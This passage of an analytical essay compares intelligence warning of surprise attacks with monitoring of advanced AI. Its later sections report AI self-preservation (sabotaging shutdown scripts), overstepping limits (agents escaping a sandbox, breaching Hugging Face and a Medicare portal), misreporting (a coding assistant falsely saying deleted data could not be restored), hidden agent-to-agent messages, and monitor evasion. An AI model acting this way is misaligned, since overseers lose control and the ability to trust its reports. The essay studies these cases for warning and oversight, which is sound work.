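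Warnings based on grievances were also too broad. Algeria, Jordan and Morocco had many of the same troubles, and their rulers survived. Bahrain's monarchy crushed its protests with Saudi help. The army's behaviour was a better guide to which rulers would fall. Soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt would not fight to save their presidents, while much of Syria's army fought for Bashar al-Assad, and civil war followed. As in Iran, analysts needed to ask what the troops would do if very large crowds appeared, and they could ask this years in advance.

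Such warnings are hard to score. Suppose an agency lists 20 shaky governments and gives each a 5 percent chance of falling in any one year. If the agency is right, about one will fall each year, and the other 19 will look like false alarms. Yet each government has about a 40 percent chance of falling within ten years, which is worth preparing for.

If the 20 governments were independent, the chance of four or more falling in the same year would be less than 2 percent. They are not independent, because people in one country watch what happens in the next. When Ben Ali fled, Egyptians learned that a police state could collapse in a month, and some of them must have become more willing to protest. Eastern Europe's governments had similarly fallen one after another in 1989. Analysts who can't predict when the first revolution will happen can still raise their estimates of the risk to similar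 governments as soon as it succeeds. For Egypt, they would have had eleven days to do this before the protests began.

The CIA's training aid recommends regular "stability audits", in which analysts re-examine their assumptions about a government and look for weaknesses. It also recommends premortems, in which they suppose that their current judgement has proved wrong and work out why. A premortem on Iran in 1978 would have begun by supposing that the Shah had fallen without using his full strength, the possibility that the analysts' theory excluded. Structured techniques have done poorly in experiments, so it would be unwise to expect too much of premortems.

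Leaders can make some preparations for a collapse without knowing when it will come. In June 1991 American intelligence agencies warned that a violent break-up of the Soviet Union might leave its republics or rival factions in control of nuclear weapons, and that a timely Western offer to help secure them could be pivotal. Congress approved money for this in November, a month before the Soviet Union collapsed, and the money would have been well spent even if the collapse had come two years later.

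Preparing for an ally's fall is more delicate, because the preparations can make the fall more likely. The United States could have sought out Khomeini's followers in 1977, but Iranians who noticed would have concluded that Washington doubted the Shah. In Kuran's model, some of them would then have been willing to join a smaller protest.

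## Whether surprise can be avoided in principle

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that governments would keep missing even attacks an enemy had planned in detail. He had worked for the Senate committee that investigated American intelligence in the 1970s, and he was arguing against reformers who thought better organisation would prevent such failures.

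### Why Betts expected failures to continue

Betts's first premise is that evidence about an enemy's intentions is ambiguous. Collecting more evidence adds noise as well as signals, so analysts can rarely be certain.

Analysts with mixed evidence reach mixed conclusions, and a leader can choose among them. The CIA began criticising the results of bombing in Southeast Asia before the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of August 1964, but it occasionally issued more hopeful papers. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew President Johnson's attention to one of the hopeful ones.

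Reforms also tend to weaken over time. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission wanted the Israeli prime minister to have an intelligence adviser from outside the army. According to Barnea, Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the job and resigned after a year, complaining of too few resources and too little cooperation. Nobody has held the post since. The army's devil's advocate department lasted longer, but it had dwindled by 2023.

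Finally, leaders often hear a correct estimate and reject it. Betts thought this caused more of the major failures than analysts overlooking evidence did. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024), a review of the debate Betts started, gives a later example. About eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Charles Allen, the senior American intelligence officer for warning, took satellite pictures of the Iraqi build-up to the National Security Council. The administration did nothing to head off the invasion. Many officials thought Iraq was only trying to frighten Kuwait into giving up a disputed oil field, which was a reasonable guess because Iraq had massed its troops during a quarrel.

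### What each remedy costs

Betts considered six popular remedies and thought that each was either impractical or likely to create a new problem while solving the old one.

Analysts could assume the worst, but then they would raise many false alarms. Michael Handel, who studied the 1973 war, told Betts how one such alarm affected David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff. Elazar had expected war in May 1973. When none came, he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers, whom he faced again in October.

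Leaders could hear rival agencies argue their cases, which Betts called multiple advocacy. He pointed out that giving every side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments as much as the right ones. A president who is not an expert then has very little time to choose between experts who disagree. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. A devil's advocate adds more material to consider, and people soon learn to discount somebody whose job is to disagree.

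Merging agencies may stop reports from getting lost between them, but it also removes second opinions. After the false estimates of Iraq's weapons, a presidential commission wanted more centres where analysts from different agencies would work together. According to CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of Betts's 2007 book of that name, he objected that such centres reduce competition between analysts, put up new barriers to sharing and become large bureaucracies. He had also noticed that Israeli reformers after the 1973 attack were proposing bodies, including a civilian agency outside the army's control, much like those the United States already had when it missed the same attack.

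Incentives push analysts towards whichever error their superiors punish less. Betts's sixth remedy was to teach people to notice their own biases, but leaders seldom have time for the lessons, and correcting one bad habit may encourage its opposite. In October 1973 the mistake was to trust finished analyses and disregard raw reports that contradicted them. When a crisis broke out over Cyprus in 1974, American officials had been reading the latest raw reports and neglecting the finished analyses.

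### Handel's paradox and Kam's accumulation of causes

Handel had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in 1977 and expressed it as a set of paradoxes. In the best known, a risky attack becomes less risky because the defender does not prepare for it.

Suppose an attack would succeed 10 percent of the time against an alert defender and 80 percent against an unready one. If the defender takes the threat seriously and is alert 90 percent of the time, the attack has a 17 percent chance of success. If the defender thinks nobody would be so reckless and is alert only 10 percent of the time, the chance is 73 percent.

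Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies this paradox to Hamas. Israeli officers judged the Jericho Wall plan by how Hamas would fare against an alert Israeli army, and correctly concluded that it would lose. They did not ask how far about 4,000 attackers could get against almost no defenders. A defender who knows about the paradox can ask both questions, so it is easier to escape than it sounds. But no army can guard against every reckless plan, because there are too many.

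Handel also thought that surprise attracts the weaker side, which cannot win on strength alone. This fits Egypt in 1973 and Hamas, but not the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia or Iraq in Kuwait, where a much stronger army still found surprise useful.

Ephraim Kam studied eleven surprise attacks, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940 to the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, and also concluded that surprise is inevitable. He thought such failures build up slowly from several causes that reinforce one another. When information is poor, analysts lean on their preconceptions, which then influence what they collect. Safeguards usually fail because each deals with only one cause.

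The six-link chain of warning gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If each link is 90 percent reliable, the chain works about 53 percent of the time. Making one link perfect raises that figure only to 59 percent, while raising all six to 95 percent, a smaller improvement at each link, raises it to 74 percent. Inquiries tend to take the first approach because they concentrate on the link that failed last time.

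### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call surprise inevitable may mean that some surprise will happen sooner or later, that nobody could have avoided a particular surprise, or that nothing can make surprises rarer. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

Betts's premises strongly support the claim that some surprise will happen eventually. Suppose a country faces 20 attempted surprise attacks over a century and has a 10 percent chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 88 percent. If it halves its failure rate to 5 percent, that chance is still 64 percent. But the reduction is well worth making, because the expected number of surprises falls from two to one, which could save tens of thousands of lives.

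The premises count against the idea that every surprise was unavoidable. If leaders often reject correct estimates, then other leaders, or the same ones on a better day, might have accepted them. Even an event without a planner need not surprise everybody. Barnea writes that the Mossad warned Israeli ministers about a year ahead that the Shah would fall, and that Israel stockpiled oil as a result. The Mossad cannot have known the date, but the government did not need it to buy oil. (One good forecast says little about the Mossad's record, since nobody has counted the rulers it expected to fall who survived.)

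Betts's argument is much weaker on whether surprises can become rarer. He shows that every remedy has drawbacks, but not that they cancel the benefits. His best support is that reforms decay, since a country usually reforms just after a surprise and may not face the next one for decades. Betts did not oppose all reform. According to the CIA's review, he complained that unrealistic expectations, such as a standard of "zero defects", get in the way of useful changes.

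The Israeli historian Azar Gat offers more direct evidence for pessimism in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024). He lists 13 attempts to start a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He says that these were the only such attempts in the twentieth century and that all of them succeeded. If he is right, the outcome did not depend on the agencies, methods or personalities involved.

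Gat's list is less conclusive than it looks. It omits the German attack on Denmark and Norway, which is on Kam's list. That attack also succeeded, but the omission shows that Gat's list is incomplete. It may also be missing a failure. Pakistan's surprise strike on Indian airfields on 3 December 1971 did little damage because the Indians had expected such an attack and put their aircraft in shelters. Gat might exclude this case because the two armies were already fighting in East Pakistan. Even if the list were complete, 13 cases is a small sample. If one attempt in five failed on average, 13 successes in a row would still occur about one time in 18.

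Attackers can also wait when the defender is ready, so the historical record may make surprise look harder to avoid than it is. If a defender is ready for eight of ten planned attacks and the attacker calls those eight off, historians will find only two attacks, both surprises. Gat considers this objection and still finds the unbroken record of surprise astonishing. But Hamas came close to attacking at least twice before October 2023, so postponement is a real possibility. Gat also treats Ukraine in 2022 as an exception, and in his reply to Barnea he denies that he considers surprise nearly inevitable.

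### Better spies, better agencies, better people

Betts's critics disagree about what would make surprise rarer. Ariel Levite, who blamed Pearl Harbor on poor collection, would look for better sources. American intelligence on Ukraine supports his view, because evidence of Russia's plan removed much of the ambiguity that Betts treated as permanent. Better collection makes successful warning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since Israel had Hamas's plan before the attack and was still surprised.

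Amy Zegart, an American political scientist, thinks the problem is more that intelligence agencies have resisted reform than that reform has failed. She found 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence in the main studies published between the end of the Cold War and 11 September 2001, and the agencies had fully carried out only 35 of them. Barnea says much the same of Israel, which has never had a comprehensive intelligence reform. If they are right, repeated surprises don't show that reform doesn't work.

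This is a good reply to anyone who says governments have tried everything, but a weaker one to Betts, who would expect agencies to resist. Zegart and Betts still disagree in the essay collection *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023). Zegart proposes a new agency for open sources such as commercial satellite pictures and the internet. Betts objects that it would become enormous and give the existing agencies an excuse to concentrate even more on secrets. A government could test this prediction by setting up a small version of the agency and watching what the others did.

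Uri Bar-Joseph blames individuals for the surprises he studied and believes key people could have prevented them, according to *Sudden Attack*, an INSS review of one of his books. He contrasts people who held to their own judgement with Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief in Korea, who adjusted his assessments to suit his commander's policy.

But a government has to choose its intelligence chiefs in peacetime, before anyone knows which faults will matter. Eli Zeira was a rising star until October 1973. A more dependable lesson is that nobody should be able to leave the best listening devices switched off while their superiors think they are working, as Zeira was able to.

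In his review of this debate, Wirtz accepts Betts's view that accurate signals are always available before a major failure, but points out that they are also available before successes and so cannot explain the difference. The difference is whether a warning reaches someone who knows that he is responsible for acting on it and is able to do so. Wirtz concludes that failure is still inevitable in the long run but that governments can make it less likely. This seems right, although the claim that accurate signals are always available is too strong. Before 11 September the agencies knew that al-Qaeda meant to attack soon, but by Wirtz's own account they could not tell where or in what form.

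Wirtz also suggests some warning signs within the intelligence service. He would take matters especially seriously when people in separate offices keep discussing the same odd activity, a few colleagues dissent loudly, or rumours spread of a harebrained enemy scheme. V.'s reports on Hamas would have qualified. But no one knows how often these signs appear when nothing follows, so their likelihood ratio is unknown, and the sensible response is a modest precaution.

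### Good forecasts and rare shocks

Betts wrote in 2023 that the agencies had done a great deal since the Cold War to train their analysts better. He asked whether this had made the analysts more accurate and answered, "I have no idea how one would try to measure results".

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, each with a numerical probability assigned by analysts, with what happened. The forecasts accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, which is very good. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They were right more often than their probabilities implied, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

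The Canadian analysts showed real skill on a measure that gives no credit for always predicting peace. Betts quotes an old story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming: "I was only wrong twice." He was right about 96 percent of the time, but he would score zero on this measure because he gave the same answer in war years and peaceful ones.

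That skill is a reason to doubt that intelligence analysis is hopeless, but it is weak evidence about how well analysts foresee rare shocks, which are too few to affect an average score. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose two analysts answer the same 1,000 questions and give the same probabilities on all but two, which concern attacks that do come. One analyst gives each attack a probability of 1 percent and the other gives each 30 percent. Their average scores will differ by about 0.001, which nobody would notice, although only the second analyst gave a usable warning.

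To compare them on surprises, an agency would have to score its forecasts of rare and damaging events separately, over many countries and many years. It would also have to include the attacks nobody thought to ask about.

### Forecasting by machine

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

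Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI systems will improve short-term political forecasting but will not end strategic surprise. He thinks they will often lack the data they need, because enemies hide it, classification rules keep it apart, or other AI systems have faked it. In 1962 the United States went 38 days without flying its U-2 spy planes over Cuba, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that Moscow had not put offensive missiles there because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner expects a system trained on the past to make the same mistake.

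*Myth of the AI Oracle*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that some limits would remain even with perfect data. Small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail months ahead. Politics is even harder to predict than the weather, because a government that learns of a forecast may change its plans.

Brenner makes a good case that surprise will not disappear. He is less convincing when he says that the future cannot be quantified with probabilities, since professionals and machines both do this with some success. Experienced people made the mistake over Cuba, so it is not unique to machines. A machine could also make surprise rarer without predicting everything.

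The opposing hope is that AI will help governments understand events around them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, lists this among the main ways AI could change the balance of power, for better or worse. Many of the failures in the historical record look easy for a machine to fix. AI could have translated the one o'clock message on the morning of Pearl Harbor, or detected that one of the CIA's al-Qaeda suspects had flown to Los Angeles. It could also assess, every day, thousands of possible attacks that no human planner would take seriously, which would partly address Schelling's "poverty of expectations".

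Monitoring that broadly produces many false alarms. A system that watches for 1,000 unlikely attacks, and gives a false alarm about each in 1 percent of weeks, will raise about ten false alarms a week, and somebody still has to decide which alarms to act on. Agreement between AI systems may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If several agencies use the same model, their identical forecasts amount to a single source, and an enemy who can also use that model can test a deception on it first. Brenner thinks that a consensus among a government's AI systems would make surprise more likely.

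The Metaculus result is limited in the same way as the Canadian one, because somebody had already chosen the questions and most of them were not about sudden attacks. The result does show that machines can do much of an analyst's routine forecasting at a professional standard. Nobody has yet shown that a minister who dismissed Allen's satellite pictures would believe a machine's forecast.

### Planning for a warning that fails

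If warning will sometimes fail, a government should arrange its defences so that it can survive a failure. Copple thinks American planners have done the opposite. Many officers below the most senior ranks assume that unambiguous warning will always arrive in time for final preparations. Israel made the same assumption before the 1973 war. It expected Egypt's visible preparations to give it 48 hours of clear notice in which to call up and move its reserves.

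Copple wants plans that start on ambiguous warning, based on how ready an enemy is to begin a war. The American military has begun to replace the terms "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" with "warning of war" and "warning of attack", which Copple welcomes but thinks still leaves room for wishful thinking. Ambiguous warning arrives often, and an army that mobilised every time a neighbour was ready to fight would exhaust itself, so such plans need first steps that are modest enough to repeat.

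Gat suggested asking what would happen if a dangerous enemy attacked with no specific warning, and then keeping enough forces in place to prevent a catastrophe. Barnea objected that this would require a much larger standing army, at the expense of the economy. Gat replied that he wanted a minimum, not a permanent state of high alert. Israel lacked even that minimum on 7 October 2023. The units on the Gaza border were at half strength for the holiday, according to Wirtz, and nobody had ordered the standard alert at dawn.

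Whether to spend money on warning or on resilience depends on how much damage each would prevent. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 2 percent a year, warning fails half the time, and each failure causes 1,000 units of damage. The expected loss is then 10 units a year. Better intelligence that cut the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent would save 2 units a year. A stronger garrison that cut the damage from an unwarned attack by a third would save about 3, even if ministers didn't believe the analysts. It might also make an attack less tempting, since Handel's paradox depends on the defender being unready.

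Intelligence services can also prepare for surprise. Bar recommends "contingency intelligence", which means planning how the service would recover from a surprise and gather the information needed to deal with the consequences. All such preparation assumes that the victim can recover from the first blow.

Resilience does not remove the need for warning. In 1973, Israel responded to the Syrian build-up by raising the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Gat believes the Golan would have fallen if either these reinforcements or Marwan's last-minute message had been missing.

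## Watching for dangerous AI: indicators, thresholds and early incidents

Governments usually improve their warning systems after a surprise. A few companies, research groups and governments are trying to build a warning system for advanced AI before one happens. They want notice of AI that could help people do serious harm, for example by breaking into well-protected computers, and of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. People who monitor AI study how systems behave and what they can do, much as military analysts study an enemy's intentions and capabilities.

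### Seven indicators of loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted the Cold War indicator list to AI after meetings with companies and researchers, expert interviews and two crisis exercises. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators:

1. scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend while appearing to comply
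2. manipulation, such as picking out vulnerable users or talking an operator into granting more access
3. deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs
4. self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
5. acquiring resources without permission, such as network access or higher system privileges
6. goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
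7. drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, an AI system learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and kept going right.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues keep Grabo's distinction between indicators and indications and report indications of all seven behaviours. In one set of 100 trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script 79 times so that it could finish its task. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said the data could not be restored.

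Some of their indications are much weaker evidence. One is the security flaws in about 12 percent of 7,700 files of AI-written code, which they class as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers write insecure code too, and a coding assistant would probably do so whether or not anyone was about to lose control of it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The shutdown trials are better evidence, but clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in some models, so part of it may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority.

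### Levels 0 to 5

The framework turns indications into a warning level. The table shortens its tests.

| Level | What would put the world there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about one indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together; and/or indications becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
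| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; and/or systems that operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects cascading across connected systems |

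The original separates the first four tests for Level 4 with semicolons, and it is unclear whether all four must be met. This affects how to rate even the deleted database, a single case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues class as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The assistant hid what it had done, and the company lost data. The case puts the world at Level 4 if any one test is enough, but counts as an isolated incident at Level 2 if all four are necessary.

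The most serious incident of 2026 is even harder to classify. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped through flaws in a shared store of software packages. They also used the store to leave each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

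The incident happened during a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the servers belonged to another company and were in real use. The agents were coordinating and had taken passwords and access nobody had given them, which fits Level 3. They also bypassed safety controls, as in Level 4. They meet a literal reading of the second test for Level 5 too, because they pursued a misaligned goal by themselves across several connected systems.

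In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 depends on whether the situation can still be reversed. By that test, what happened in July was Level 3, because OpenAI stopped the evaluations and had shut down the models concerned by the end of the month. This is the most sensible reading, but the published table allows others.

In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That breach would be an isolated incident at Level 2 on its own, but together with the July intrusion it begins to look like the consistent pattern that defines Level 3.

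The scale also does not define how many incidents are "multiple" or "widespread", or how long must pass without an incident before the level falls. A hundred incidents in a thousand uses would mean something different from a hundred in a billion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, although their examples put it at 2 or higher when they published. They also do not attach a response to each level, so a minister who heard that the level had risen to 3 would still have to work out what to do.

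### Thresholds that trigger precautions

Several leading developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will take further precautions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

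OpenAI applied this to a model called GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser that had only opened a file.

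Applying the threshold still requires judgement, because "many" systems is not a specific number. Irregular, an outside tester, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 39 percent of its hard challenges and Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI could reasonably have waited for an Elite success, but it chose the higher rating. Erring on the side of caution is better if unnecessary precautions do much less harm than a missed danger.

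### How quickly a test goes out of date

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

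The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had turned off the models' safeguards. The result therefore measures what the models can do, and members of the public would find it harder to repeat with the released versions.

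The institute also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that later models exceeded the earlier projections.

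Testing can lag behind growth like this. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled testing as a way of tracking danger over time. In their model, testing can underestimate how dangerous AI has become or be late to detect that a system has crossed a threshold. Uncertainty about how abilities will grow and competition between developers make both failures worse.

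A simpler calculation shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose a company sets its threshold at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. It tests every three months, and each round has an even chance of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold. On average, the first round comes a month and a half after the crossing and one round misses it, so the company finds out four and a half months late. By then, models can manage tasks of about 12 hours if the length of the tasks they can manage doubles every eight months, or about 15 and a half hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

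At the faster rate, the company would have to raise the alarm at about four hours to find out in time. It would then sometimes restrict a model months before it needed to. Testing more often, or with tests that miss less, would shorten the delay without causing these early restrictions, but the testers would also have to keep building harder tests.

### What the "Critical" rating triggered

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It had suspected this earlier and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety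 overview* (2026).

The rating therefore led to a delay and extra precautions but did not stop the release. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer, but that was a response to the July intrusion. The company itself wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. The AI Security Institute said in December that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. This outside confirmation is useful, but it came three months after the first of them went on sale.

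Evidence on whether the safeguards were good enough is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest July tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it got stuck. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper, without permission, with software that others would install. Both results can be right, because OpenAI based its test on the July tasks, so Astra's score is mainly evidence that it would not repeat what happened then.

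OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. Any threshold that depends on testing is less reliable if systems behave differently when tested.

### The alarms before the July intrusion

Staff at OpenAI saw parts of the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

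On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the store. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the flaws they knew about, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

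As with the two hijackers in San Diego, several people each handled part of the case. The purpose of the test also helps explain the advice of 27 June. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so a network scan was weak evidence of trouble, as troops near a border are during exercise season. The message board deserved more attention because the task did not require one.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the August version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely.

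Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation, which found the next day that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. OpenAI has since given staff 30 minutes to establish that one of the most severe alerts is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This fits the alarm rule, because mistakenly pausing a test usually does much less harm than letting a real intrusion continue.

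### Who heard about it, and when

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that "multiple red flags" had preceded the intrusion. An agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Employees had sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once.

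The attorneys general took all of this from Reuters, which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices. OpenAI's own reports, published on 26 August, are better evidence that it missed warnings, because they give dates for the sighting in late May and the alarm on 27 June. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

The letter told OpenAI to keep its records and to stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The demand to stop testing is understandable, since a safety test had caused the harm. But without such tests OpenAI would have had much less evidence that Astra was at the Critical level, and might have released it with weaker safeguards.

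Moving the tests to independent organisations would not remove the danger. OpenAI has disclosed incidents at outside testers, where a badly configured environment let its models reach the internet. The AI Security Institute has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own tests.

The Australian government learned of the June breach of its Medicare portal in September, about three months later. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates do not show when OpenAI found out, so it is unclear from them whether the company was slow to notice the breach or slow to tell the government.

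Public registers that depend on the news can't list a breach that nobody has made public. The monitor behind the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classifies AI incidents and hazards from press articles. It could list Astra's release at once because OpenAI had announced it.

### No fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect one unmistakable warning of AI that could match them at most kinds of thinking. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Among people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

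Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm helps mainly by creating common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no event to do this for advanced AI before it was too late, because after each advance respectable people would still be able to say that advanced AI was decades away. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and the two of them flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who would act after an alarm should act without waiting for one.

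Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often hear a real fire alarm and carry on with what they are doing, or look for other evidence before they leave. She thought that lesser events, open discussion and the example of others could also make people readier to act. If she is right, the lack of a perfect alarm for AI is less unusual than Yudkowsky suggested, since people deal with most dangers without one.

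Later writers have asked what effect a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, would have. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was pessimistic in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), pointing out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The example is a fair warning against optimism, but one case cannot show how governments usually respond, and people disagreed about whether such research had anything to do with the pandemic.

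In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that they change policy more readily when an organised group already has proposals to put forward. For example, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped break a long deadlock in Congress over who should pay for such spills, and Congress passed a law the next year.

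The events of 2026 support parts of all these arguments. OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world, paused some training and changed its rules. The attorneys general acted within two weeks of the intrusion's disclosure. Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general needed everyone else to agree before acting, which supports Grace's argument.

But they disagreed on what the warning was about. OpenAI took it as evidence that capable agents in general can get around technical controls. The attorneys general cited consumer-protection and privacy laws, and described a company that had been careless with a dangerous product. A reader could accept either account and still think loss of control is a remote danger, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

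Birkland's work helps explain why the attorneys general responded by using laws they already enforced, and OpenAI by extending monitors it already had. The Medicare breach was a poor focusing event in his sense because the government learned of it months late, and by then much of the argument was about the delay.

Yudkowsky's claim that agreement will not come in time is much harder to test. Like the CIA's belief that the Shah would use all his force if he were really in danger, it could be disproved only by the event that would settle the matter anyway. A government can still prepare for the possibility that Yudkowsky is right by deciding now which incidents developers must report and how quickly, and what evidence would make it order a test or a training run to stop.

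## Where the comparison between surprise attack and AI breaks down

The indicators and thresholds now used for AI come partly from methods that analysts developed for watching armies. AI systems differ from armies in ways that sometimes make warning harder and sometimes make it easier.

### No plan and no date

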